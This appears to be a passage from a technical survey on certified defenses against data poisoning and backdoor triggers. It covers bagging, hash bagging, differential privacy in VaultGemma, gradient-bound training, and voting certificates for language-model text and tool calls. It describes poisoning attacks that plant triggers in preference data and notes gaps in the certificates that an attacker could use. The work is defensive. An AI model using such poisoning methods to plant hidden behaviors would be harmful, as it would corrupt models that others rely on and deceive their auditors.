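of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.01 this margin is 0.163 for 100 models, 0.051 for 1,000 and 0.016 for 10,000. An auditor who measures only one average rate does not have to split δ across prompts.

The two errors add, so with 50 replaced examples, samples of 100 examples each, and 1,000 models, the measured average lies within 0.095 + 0.051 = 0.146 of the average that the unaltered data would have given. Training more models shrinks only the second term. To shrink the first, the auditor must use smaller samples or trust more of the data. Both terms concern models trained on s examples, so neither covers the difference between those models and the full-data model that comes from training on fewer examples.

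### Attackers who know which samples were drawn

The contamination bound assumes that the attacker chooses the changes without knowing the samples. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this assumption matters. It gives an exact certificate for a particular set of samples, which the attacker may know in full. One test used 50 samples of 1,200 images each from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. Against five changed images, the certificate of Jia and colleagues covered 6,633 of 10,000 test predictions, while the exact certificate for known samples covered none.

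Each image appears in one of the 50 samples on average, but by chance a few appear in six or more. An attacker who knows the samples can pick five such images and reach more than half of the models, while one who has to pick five images before the draw will reach about five models.

Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging for cases where the samples have to be public or fixed in advance. The defender chooses a sample size and uses a hash function to split the dataset into disjoint sets of about that size. If the defender needs more models, a second hash function splits the whole dataset again, and so on. For instance, with six examples and samples of three, the first hash supplies two training sets, and a third requires a second hash. An inserted or deleted example can affect at most one training set per hash function, and an edited one at most two, so no example can appear in unusually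 many samples.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a bank-marketing dataset with 40 models, each trained on 5 percent of the data. Against four insertions or deletions, hash bagging certified 9,301 of 10,000 predictions, compared with 1,870 for ordinary bagging when the attacker knows the samples. Accuracy on clean data was about the same.

With one hash function, hash bagging is identical to voting over disjoint shards. On Fashion-MNIST, adding more hash functions slightly lowered the number of certified predictions, because each poisoned example then reached more models. The main advantage of hash bagging over disjoint shards is that a defender can choose the sample size and the number of models separately.

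### How many answers one attacker can change at once

A certificate for a single test input assumes that the attacker chose every change to the training data to affect that input. An attacker who wants to change many answers has to do it with one altered dataset, and the best changes for one input may have little effect on another.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three models that vote on three test inputs. Each input gets two correct votes and one wrong one, and a different model is wrong each time. An attacker who controls one model can overturn the vote on any single input by choosing a model that was right about it, so no input can be certified on its own. But each model is already wrong on one input, and controlling it can't change the result there, so at least one of the three predictions stays correct.

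A collective certificate counts the answers that must survive in this way. Chen and colleagues look for the attack that changes the most answers by solving an optimization problem with a yes-or-no variable for each training example, or for each model under hash bagging. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, so they split the test inputs into groups, solve each group separately and add up the worst cases. The total is an upper bound on the number of answers an attack can change.

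On a dataset of electricity prices, with 20 models and one inserted or deleted example, the separate certificates limited the number of changed answers to 142 out of 10,000. The collective certificate lowered the limit to 85. On CIFAR-10, with 50 models and five insertions or deletions, the limit fell from 2,732 to 2,146. The gain usually shrinks as the attacker's budget grows, because it becomes easier to find one set of changes that overturns most of the vulnerable answers.

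Collective certificates also limit how much an attacker can change the share of prompts on which the vote shows a behavior. If an attacker can change at most 20 of 100 answers, that share can change by at most 0.20. The contamination bound gives a similar limit for the individual models' average rate of the behavior, and computing it requires no optimization.

### Triggers in the test input

The bagging certificate guarantees that the vote on one fixed input is the same after training on poisoned data as after training on clean data. That input may contain a trigger, but a defender usually doesn't know the trigger. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) certifies the stronger property that the vote on an altered input after poisoned training is the same as the vote on the original input after clean training.

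BagFlip draws random samples as bagging does and then adds noise. Each feature of each sampled example, such as a black or white pixel, keeps its value with a set probability and otherwise changes at random. BagFlip adds the same kind of noise to the test input. The noise sometimes erases the trigger and sometimes creates it by chance, which makes the clean and altered versions harder to tell apart.

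The Neyman–Pearson step becomes more complicated, because the same noisy sample can arise from either dataset with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give an example that reduces to three kinds of outcome. The first has probability 0.4 under clean data and 0.1 under poisoned data, the second has probability 0.5 under both, and the third has probability 0.1 under clean data and 0.4 under poisoned data. Suppose one answer gets 95 percent of the vote under clean data. In the worst case, that answer comes from all outcomes of the first two kinds and half of the third. Its probability under poisoned data is then 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is still a majority.

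The first tests covered attacks without triggers and used samples of 100 MNIST images. Plain bagging could certify nothing once the attacker had changed more than 0.66 percent of the training images. If the attacker could alter only one pixel per image, BagFlip still certified 46 percent of test images with 1 percent of the training set poisoned. But if the attacker could rewrite images completely, plain bagging did better on MNIST at every level of poisoning, because BagFlip's noise made its models less accurate.

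BagFlip certified 92 percent of test images of 0s and 1s against one-pixel triggers with 3 percent of the training set poisoned. Its certified radius for triggers was almost zero on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on a collection of malware.

Rose and Oprea extend the approach to other kinds of noise and find a similar limit. On MNIST, tightly limiting how much the attacker could change each image raised the certified radius substantially, but doubling the allowed change removed nearly all the gain. A designer of fine-tuning data can write anything, so an auditor could expect little benefit from adding noise. A trigger for a language model may also be a whole phrase, and replacing a tenth or a fifth of all words at random would garble most prompts.

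### Choosing between random samples and disjoint shards

The methods place different demands on the auditor.

| | Disjoint shards | Random samples | Hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sets | Separate | May overlap | Overlap only across hash functions |
| Guarantee | Exact | Holds with a stated probability | Exact |
| Training must be repeatable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacker may know the training sets in advance | Yes | No | Yes |

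The exact methods need repeatable training because their proofs count votes that cannot have changed. Methods based on random sampling don't need it, because their vote probabilities already include any randomness in training. This is useful for language models, since parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order between runs, and fixing the random seed therefore does not always reproduce a model exactly. Even with shards, bounding an average behavior rate does not require repeatable training, because an attacker who changes r of k shards can move the expected average by at most r/k, however random the training is.

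Which method gives the larger radius depends on the winner's lead, as a calculation from the two theorems shows for 50,000 examples, training sets of 100, and 500 models. If the vote is unanimous, disjoint shards certify 250 insertions or deletions, which may mean only 125 edits. Random samples certify 310 changes of any kind, even after allowing for sampling error with the settings of Jia and colleagues. They do better because two changed examples sometimes fall in the same sample, where the second does no further harm, while an attacker who knows the hash can put each one in a different shard. If the winner has 55 percent of the votes and the runner-up 35 percent, the shards certify about 50 insertions or deletions. The random samples then certify nothing, because 500 models are too few to establish at the same confidence level which answer leads.

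Shard models, whose certificates are exact, can also certify new inputs indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues point out that a probabilistic method has to retrain its models after a fixed number of predictions, because each new certificate uses up part of the allowed failure probability.

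## Training methods that limit the influence of each example

A defender can train a single model on all the data, rather than combining many models, and bound how much a few changed examples can affect it. This is done either by changing how the model learns or by tracking its parameters through training. These methods avoid having to extrapolate from models trained on less data. But their proofs hold only for the exact training procedure they analyze, so an auditor who relies on such a proof must make sure that the final run uses the same procedure.

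### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy so that people could analyze sensitive records, such as medical files, without revealing much about any one person. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the same property as a defense against poisoning. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

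Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

The probability is over the random noise in training. In this section, ε and δ are the standard privacy parameters, not the tolerance and failure probability of a forecast. A small ε means that changing one example has little effect on the probabilities of different models, and δ allows a tiny additional change in those probabilities. S can be any set of models, such as all models that flatter the user on more than 30 percent of test prompts. If the probability of getting such a model is p, changing one example can raise it to at most e^ε p + δ.

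Ordinary training repeatedly draws a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to adjust the parameters to fit that example better, and moves the parameters according to the average. The usual private version makes two changes. It clips each gradient, meaning that it limits the gradient's length so that no example can push too hard, and it adds random noise. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, write the resulting average as

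(1/B) · Σ cᵢgᵢ + (σ/B) · N(0, I).

B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, cᵢ is the factor that clips it, σ is the noise level, and N(0, I) is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, one for each parameter. Drawing batches at random gives further protection, because most steps then leave out any given example.

Noise is a bigger problem in larger models. Clipping caps an example's gradient at the same size however wide a layer is, but the noise affects every parameter in the layer. According to Wang, Bu and Zhang, the ratio of noise to signal grows with the square root of the layer's width. Making every layer four times as wide doubles the ratio, and restoring it takes a batch twice as large. They add that training can still work when the noise is larger than the signal.

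### The effect of several changed examples

The definition covers one changed example, but applying it repeatedly covers k. Change the examples one at a time, so that D = D₀, D₁, …, D_k = D′ and each dataset differs from the next in one example. The first step gives Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ. Applying the definition again to the probability on the right gives a factor of e^(2ε), and after k steps,

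Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the last term is about 16δ. With ε = 2 and the same k, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large for the bound to be of any use.

The same inequality holds for the expected behavior rate, the average over training runs. The ranges below are calculated by applying the group bound, without its δ term, to both the behavior and its absence.

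| Expected rate on the original data | 10 changes, ε = 0.1 | 1 change, ε = 2 | 10 changes, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04–0.27% | 0.01–0.74% | 0–100% |
| 5% | 1.8–14% | 0.7–37% | 0–100% |
| 30% | 11–74% | 4–90% | 0–100% |

The private bound multiplies the original rate, so it is much tighter for rare behaviors than for common ones. The bound for random samples adds a fixed amount. With ten of 50,000 examples replaced and 100 examples per sample, the average rate can move by at most 2 percentage points. This is far tighter than the private bound when the behavior rate is 30 percent, but looser when the rate is 0.1 percent. The random-sample bound also applies only to models trained on 100 examples, while the private bound applies to the model trained on all the data.

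Ma and colleagues express the result as a limit on an attacker. They give each model a score that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants, and assume that the attacker knows everything about the training except the random noise. If the score is never negative and δ = 0, changing k examples cannot reduce the average score below e^(−kε) times its original value. Halving the average score therefore takes at least ln 2/ε changes, which rounds up to seven at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 2. When δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker and no longer rules out reducing the average score to zero with enough changes.

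They also built attacks on two simple kinds of private learner. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough training examples, as the theory predicts, but did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Private training may protect better than the bound guarantees, but an auditor who needs a proof has to assume that stronger attacks exist.

### What VaultGemma's privacy level would certify

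*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model from Google. At its release, the model was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its published privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

Reaching that level took 100,000 training steps with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch. The dataset of 13 trillion tokens amounts to roughly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch. At each step, the noise added to each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the maximum length of a clipped gradient.

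The table compares the result with the older GPT-2 and with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give FactScore, the percentage of statements in a model's text that a reference source supports.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
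| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The method worked well for its intended purpose. They found no memorized training text in the privately trained VaultGemma, although every earlier Gemma model had some.

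The published level is almost worthless as a poisoning certificate for more than one sequence. Inserting or deleting one sequence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 7.4. For ten sequences, which are less than a billionth of the training data, the limit is a factor of 485 million plus an added probability of 0.008. To guarantee that a behavior stays below 50 percent after ten such changes, the auditor would have to know that its expected rate was below about one in a billion before them.

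The guarantee weakens further because of how it counts changes. It compares datasets in which one sequence is present or blank, so replacing a sequence counts as two changes. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. An attacker who added one short document could therefore alter seven sequences, which gives a factor of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million. A longer document would fill more sequences. A bound computed directly from the noise, rather than from the published ε and δ, would be tighter for groups of sequences, but Sinha and colleagues do not report one.

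Private fine-tuning is more relevant to an auditor than private pretraining. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models with the software library that trained VaultGemma. But a small dataset limits the batch size, which increases the noise in the average gradient. If a designer submits 2,400 examples, the batch can't hold more than 2,400, and by the formula above the noise would be more than 200 times as large as in VaultGemma's training at the same σ. Fine-tuning needs far fewer steps, which allows a lower σ for the same ε, but the auditor would want an ε well below 2, which requires a higher σ.

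### Tracking every parameter through training

Private training makes a few changed examples hard to notice by adding noise. A second approach adds no noise and calculates how far those examples could move each parameter. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, so that training on any permitted version of the data must end somewhere between them. The algorithm runs alongside ordinary training:

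1. Set both limits of each parameter to its starting value.
2. For each example in the next batch, calculate the range of gradients that it could produce with any parameters inside the current limits.
3. Assume that up to n examples in the batch are poisoned in the worst possible way, and calculate the smallest and largest average gradient that could result.
4. Lower each parameter's lower limit by the learning rate times the largest average gradient, and its upper limit by the learning rate times the smallest.
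5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

If the attacker can write arbitrary examples, a single poisoned example could have an enormous gradient, so the training procedure must clip every entry of every gradient to lie between −κ and κ. For each parameter, Step 3 gets the upper limit by dropping the n smallest gradient values and adding n values of κ. It gets the lower limit by dropping the n largest and adding n values of −κ. If the attacker can only alter examples slightly, the method needs no clipping and leaves the training procedure unchanged.

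After training, the auditor calculates the worst behavior of any model within the final limits. Every permitted dataset leads to a model within those limits, so no permitted dataset can produce worse behavior. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the share of test inputs on which a model's output falls outside a set of safe answers. If "safe" means "not flattering", that share is a behavior rate, and the method proves an upper bound on it for the full-data model.

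The difficulty is that the gap between the limits can never shrink, even when real training would bring different models together. Subtracting the two updates in step 4 shows that the gap grows at every step by the learning rate times the width of the gradient's range.

A toy calculation that is not in either paper shows how quickly the limits can widen. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and learns the average, m, of some numbers, with gradient θ − m and a learning rate of 0.1. Two training runs that start 1 apart are 0.9 apart after one step and 0.005 apart after 50. The algorithm's limits also start 1 apart, but it treats the parameter and its gradient as independent, so it allows for a high parameter value combined with the gradient of a low one. The gradient's range is as wide as the gap between the limits, so each step widens the gap by 10%, to 1.1 after one step and 117 after 50.

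An experiment with a ten-parameter model points to the same cause. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues trained the model on 128 points for 14 steps and allowed for one wrong label. The fast algorithm took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 340. Calculating each step exactly but separately reduced the width to 199. Calculating all 14 steps together exactly reduced it to 15 but took 54 minutes. Most of the looseness therefore comes from ignoring how successive steps depend on each other.

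Another source of error is that the fast algorithm assumes the worst n examples for every parameter at once, although the n worst examples for one parameter are usually not the worst for the next. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with a network's depth, and they are loose for tasks with many classes. Shorter training helps, and so do large batches, because n poisoned examples then make up a smaller share of each batch.

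The largest test used a network that predicts steering angles from road images, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. Fine-tuning changed only the fully connected layers. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on eye scans, half of which came from a class that an attacker might have mislabeled. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 of the 3,000 suspect scans in each batch could have wrong labels. Calculating the limits made each training step take 1.3 to 2.1 times as long in three of the four applications, and nearly ten times as long on the eye scans.

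Voting remains stronger where the two approaches can be compared. The method of Sosnin, Müller and colleagues never exceeds the certified accuracy of a vote over 3,000 shard models against altered labels on MNIST, although it takes seconds and the vote takes about 20 hours. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the proof assumes that the starting values and the order of the examples are fixed.

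### Bounding the average loss

An older result avoids following the training process. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) considers a defender who deletes outliers and then finds the model with the lowest total loss on the remaining data. The loss measures how badly a model fits an example and is never negative. The attacker knows the clean data and the defense, and adds a number of poisoned examples equal to a fraction *a* of the number of clean ones.

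Take any fixed model θ. The trained model minimizes the total loss, so its total on the clean and poisoned data cannot exceed that of θ. Its loss on the clean data alone is no larger than this total. The average clean loss of the trained model is therefore at most

(average clean loss of θ) + a · (largest loss of θ on any example that could pass the filter).

Every θ gives a valid bound, so the defender can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The search also produces a candidate attack, which shows how close the bound is to the true worst case. The argument assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that deleting outliers from the clean data hardly affects the model.

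When poisoned examples equaled 30 percent of the clean data, the method certified an error of at most 7 percent for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and at most 10 percent for telling dogs from fish in photographs. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4 percent on either task. But adding only 3 percent poisoned data raised the error on movie reviews from 12 to 23 percent, because reviews have so many irrelevant features that a harmful example can easily pass the filter.

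All these results assume that the filter uses the true center of each class. When the filter estimated the centers from the poisoned data, an attack with 30 percent poisoned data shifted the estimates and raised the error on 1s and 7s to 40 percent. An auditor who screens a designer's data should therefore set the screening rule using data other than the designer's.

The guarantee applies only to the average loss, not to any particular output. In these experiments, the loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input. If the average loss on 1,000 inputs is at most 0.1, up to 100 of them may be wrong, and the bound does not identify which ones. An attacker could therefore get the desired answer on one chosen input while hardly changing the average. This matters less to an auditor measuring how often a behavior occurs, since that rate is also an average. But a bound of this size is too loose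 to show whether a behavior appears on one prompt in a thousand.

A more serious obstacle is that the proof needs a convex loss, which guarantees that training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best model. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so an attacker could try to steer training toward a bad local minimum. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the bound for evaluating a defense in advance. An auditor with a trusted dataset could use it in a similar way.

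### Carrying a forecast over from a trusted dataset

Suppose the auditor has a trusted reference dataset, D₀, perhaps one that people wrote and have used before, and the designer proposes a version D with a few changes. The auditor can count the changes by comparing the two files, without relying on the designer's claims. If the proof covers that many changes, the auditor can use what they know about training on D₀ to bound what can happen after training on D.

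With certified gradient-based training, the auditor runs the algorithm once on D₀ and obtains lower and upper limits on the behavior rate that hold for every D within the permitted number of changes. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues distinguish predictions certified to be correct from those certified only to stay the same. A forecaster needs only the second kind. On a dataset of household electricity use, their bounds on the average error remained informative even when an attacker could alter every training example slightly, but someone who writes text can make larger alterations.

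Differential privacy fits the definition of a sound forecast directly. Suppose the auditor uses D₀ to fix a forecast F and a tolerance t, and let S be the set of models whose behavior rate differs from F by more than t. By the group bound, the probability that training on D produces a model in S is at most e^(kε) times the probability for D₀, plus the small term. The forecast therefore keeps the same tolerance on D, with a higher bound on its probability of failure.

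If the auditor trains 1,000 times on D₀ and every behavior rate falls within t of F, the failure probability for D₀ is below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With ε = 0.1, the failure probability for any dataset with up to ten changes is below about 0.8 percent, plus 16δ. The auditor can do these runs before the designer submits anything and reuse them for every later submission. At ε = 2, the same guarantee would require more than 100 billion runs.

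The private bound can also cover triggers the auditor has not found. For any fixed prompt that contains a trigger, S can be the set of models that misbehave on it. If training on D₀ would almost never produce such a model, ten changed examples at ε = 0.1 can make that outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, plus the small term. The auditor still needs good reason to believe that the trusted data would not teach a model to respond to the trigger.

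These methods don't help when the designer writes the whole dataset, because no trusted dataset is close to it. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 2,400 changed examples would require an ε of about 0.0004, and at that level the model could learn almost nothing reliably from the data.

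## Certificates for language-model outputs and behavior rates

The certificates described so far protect a single choice, such as which digit an image shows. But a language model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) shows how voting over shards can certify generated text.

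### Why a class certificate does not fit text

Suppose 20 shard models write a response together by voting on each token. A certificate for the tenth token is based on the votes for that token, which the models cast after reading the first nine. If an attacker changes the third token, every shard model reads different text from then on, including the models whose training data the attacker didn't touch, so the vote count for the tenth token no longer applies.

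A second difficulty is the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and most differences among them don't matter. A response that begins with "To" instead of "You" may give exactly the same advice. A certificate that counts every such change as a success for the attacker will often have a tiny radius, even when the attacker can't make the model produce anything dangerous.

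Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties. A response is stable against k changes if no k insertions or deletions in the training data can change any of its tokens. It is valid against k changes if no k insertions or deletions can make the ensemble produce a specified harmful output. Stability matters for a laboratory protocol in which 2.3 grams must not become 2.2. Validity may be enough for household advice, where it can guarantee that the ensemble won't be made to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

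Stability is the simpler property to certify. If an attacker alters a response, some token must be the first to change, and every shard model has received the original text up to that point. The ordinary vote count is therefore correct for that token, so the radius for the first L tokens is the smallest of their L separate radii.

### Targeted Partition Aggregation

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many examples an attacker must change before a particular token wins the vote. Like the partition theorem, TPA assumes that changing one example in a shard lets the attacker choose the vote of the model trained on that shard.

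In an invented example, a user asks how to clean a counter, and the response so far ends with "mix bleach with". Twenty shard models vote on the next token, and none votes for the dangerous one.

| Next token | Original votes | After 6 changes | After 7 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| cold | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ammonia | 0 | 6 | 7 |

One change leaves "water" ahead of "cold" by 10 to 9, and a second puts "cold" in front, so the token is stable against only one change. But "cold" is harmless, and an attacker who wants "ammonia" has to bring both leading tokens below it. The attack that needs the fewest changes takes three votes from "water", leaving it level with "cold", and then takes votes from the two alternately. After six changes, "water" still leads "ammonia" by 7 to 6. The seventh change makes "ammonia" win, so the response is valid against six changes.

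The same count works for any vote. If the harmful token starts with v_t votes, r changes can raise it to v_t + r, and every rival c must then end with at most v_t + r − 1. Leaving ties aside, r changes are enough exactly when

Σ max(0, v_c − (v_t + r − 1)) ≤ r,

where the sum runs over the rivals. The left side is the number of votes that the attacker must take from them.

A validity certificate covers only the outputs on its list. This works well when the list can be complete, as when a model chooses one of 150 tools. It works much less well for advice, because a harmful recommendation can be worded in countless ways and ruling out one wording gives little assurance about the rest. Nobody could list every output that would count as a behavior such as flattery.

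### Phrases and batches of prompts

To certify against a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker repeat the TPA count at each token, with the earlier words of the phrase already in place, and take the smallest radius. This is more cautious than necessary if the attacker has to make the model produce the whole phrase. The attacker must then win the vote at every token with one altered dataset, so the largest radius is a valid bound, although the paper doesn't use it. The smallest radius also covers the harder case in which the opening words are already in the text, perhaps because the user typed them.

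Voting on every token is slow, because no shard model can continue until all of them have voted. In the phrase-level version, each model writes m tokens by itself and the ensemble votes on the whole phrase. For validity, this divides the number of voting rounds by m. The drawback is that models that agree can split their votes. If 20 models give the same advice in 20 different wordings, each wording gets one vote.

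Voting on five-token phrases certified the first ten tokens about as strongly as voting token by token, and later phrases had larger radii. Ghitu and Wicker explain that the models tend to settle into stock refusals, especially when each model is given little data. A large radius can therefore mean that the shard models have learned too little to differ.

In the multi-turn version, the attacker needs the harmful answer to persist after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". The attacker must then win several votes with one altered dataset, so Ghitu and Wicker use a collective certificate. In their experiments, they apply it to batches of 100 separate prompts.

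### Tool calls certified with 500 shards

The largest experiment used an agent that had to call the right tool for a user's request. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools, split them into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's choice as harmful.

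On the median test prompt, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool. With 500 shards, this guarantee can't exceed about 250 examples. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models in sequence on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove most of that delay but require correspondingly more processors.

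A median radius of 249 means that, on a typical prompt, all but a few of the 500 models gave the same answer. Part of this agreement could come from the shared starting model. If Ghitu and Wicker had used 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B without fine-tuning, the copies would have agreed on every prompt, so every answer would have had the maximum radius, even though the models had 40 percent accuracy and had learned nothing from the data.

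Two results suggest that the agreement does not come only from the models' shared starting point. Accuracy rose by 27 points, so the models must have learned something in common from their shards. And when Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers, the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54 percent, even though training fewer layers should keep the models closer to that starting point.

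The published radii don't show whether the ensemble changed or repeated the starting model's answer to a prompt. An auditor could check this with little compute by running the starting model on the same prompts. A near-unanimous vote against the starting model's answer is good evidence that nearly every shard pushed in the same direction. But if nearly all the votes match that answer, this may only show that 100 examples were too few to change anything.

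The certificate also assumes that the starting model is clean. If someone had poisoned it, all 500 copies would begin with the same fault and could vote almost unanimously for the attacker's choice. The certificate would then guarantee that choice against nearly 250 changes to the fine-tuning data.

### Certificates for preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also split Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless preference dataset into 20 shards and trained three kinds of small model on them. They used direct preference optimization, a common method for training on preference data. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the first token has a certificate. For validity, the harmful targets were responses that people had rated helpful but that could be unsafe. The run-off column uses Run-Off Election, in which every model chooses between the top two candidates.

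| Model | Changed examples | Stable, plain vote | Stable, run-off | Valid, TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5 | 70.2 | 96.3 | 99.1 |
| | 9 | 45.5 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5 | 45.2 | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| | 9 | 9.6 | 42.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5 | 67.4 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| | 9 | 22.5 | 53.9 | 38.6 |

The run-off helps far more here than it did with images, where the run-off itself added less than five points. This is probably because a large vocabulary gives the models many reasonable first tokens to split their votes among. With nine changes, the run-off even certifies more first tokens as unchanged than TPA certifies as not becoming the harmful token, although the two tests used slightly different sampling settings.

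These certificates cover only the start of a response. The plain vote certifies, on average, about the first six tokens against one change and less than one token against nine changes. TPA rules out the harmful continuation for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and for eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

The collective certificate for validity gives much higher figures than TPA applied to each prompt separately. For Gemma2-2B and nine changes, Ghitu and Wicker report that it covers 95.5 percent of first tokens, compared with 26.2 percent for TPA. A rough check suggests that 95.5 percent is too high. TPA left 34 percent of these prompts uncertified against seven changes. On one such prompt, the models might split 13 to 7 between two harmless tokens. An attacker who controls nine shards can make all nine models give the harmful token on every prompt, and on this prompt about 90 percent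 of the possible sets of nine shards would give that token the most votes. A single attack should therefore succeed on far more than 4.5 percent of prompts. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the separate TPA figures are safer to use.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, the method in the tool experiment, is more secure than preference training. But the two experiments differ in their tasks, data and number of shards, so comparing their radii can't establish which method is more secure.

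### A good defense can be a poor forecast

The most useful experiment for an auditor tests an attack far beyond what the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10 percent of the preference data so that a trigger would make the model bring up a particular subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They compared a single model trained on all the data with the vote over 20 shard models. Attack success is the rate at which the subject comes up when the trigger is present, minus the rate for a model trained on clean data. The table shows four of the 12 combinations they tested at the more random of two sampling settings.

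| Model and subject | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Tesla | 48.9% | 5.73% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, immigration | 40.5% | 2.90% |
| OLMo-1B, immigration | 15.7% | 0.00% |
| Gemma2-2B, Trump | 5.87% | 1.56% |

The ensemble resisted the attack better in every combination, at both settings. No certificate explains this, because with 20 shards an answer can be certified against at most about ten changes, and poisoning 10 percent of the data is enough to put poisoned examples in every shard.

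However, the ensemble forecasts the single model badly, as the vote over 16 image models did. It gives a lower figure for immigration in OLMo-1B than for Trump in Gemma2-2B, but the order is reversed for the single models.

As with the images, there are two possible causes. The shard models may hardly have learned the behavior, since each trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. The vote may also have hidden it. If each of 21 models independently showed a behavior on 30 percent of prompts, a majority would show it on fewer than 3 percent. Voting on each token hides even more, because models that mention Tesla at different points in a response never form a majority for the word. The rates of the 20 shard models would show how much each cause contributes, but Ghitu and Wicker give rates only for the single model and the ensemble.

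Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) do report separate rates in *Defense via Consensus*. They study a developer who buys data from several suppliers, any of whom may have corrupted every example they supply, so a certificate that covers only a limited number of corrupted examples doesn't help. In one experiment, they fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a language-understanding task plus medical advice. Three copies trained on harmful advice gave bad answers 48.75, 57.5 and 55 percent of the time, while three trained on sound advice did so 3.75, 6.25 and 2.5 percent of the time.

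Narang and colleagues then combined the models in groups of four and trained a pooled model on the corresponding mix of data. Their three-of-four rule gives each token the third-highest of its four probabilities, so a token gets a high probability only if at least three models give it one. Their unanimous rule keeps only the changes from the starting model that all four models share. The average in the second column is calculated from the separate rates.

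| Models trained on harmful advice | Average of the four models | Pooled model | Three-of-four rule | Unanimous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 29.1% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 41.3% | 42.5% | 45.0% | 3.8% |

The unanimous rule is the best defense in the table but the worst forecast when most of the data is harmful, because its figure stays low and nearly constant across the rows while the pooled model's rate doubles. The three-of-four rule outputs the bad advice once three models support it, which is why Narang and colleagues caution that agreement measures support, not correctness. The plain average is within six points of the pooled model's rate in every row.

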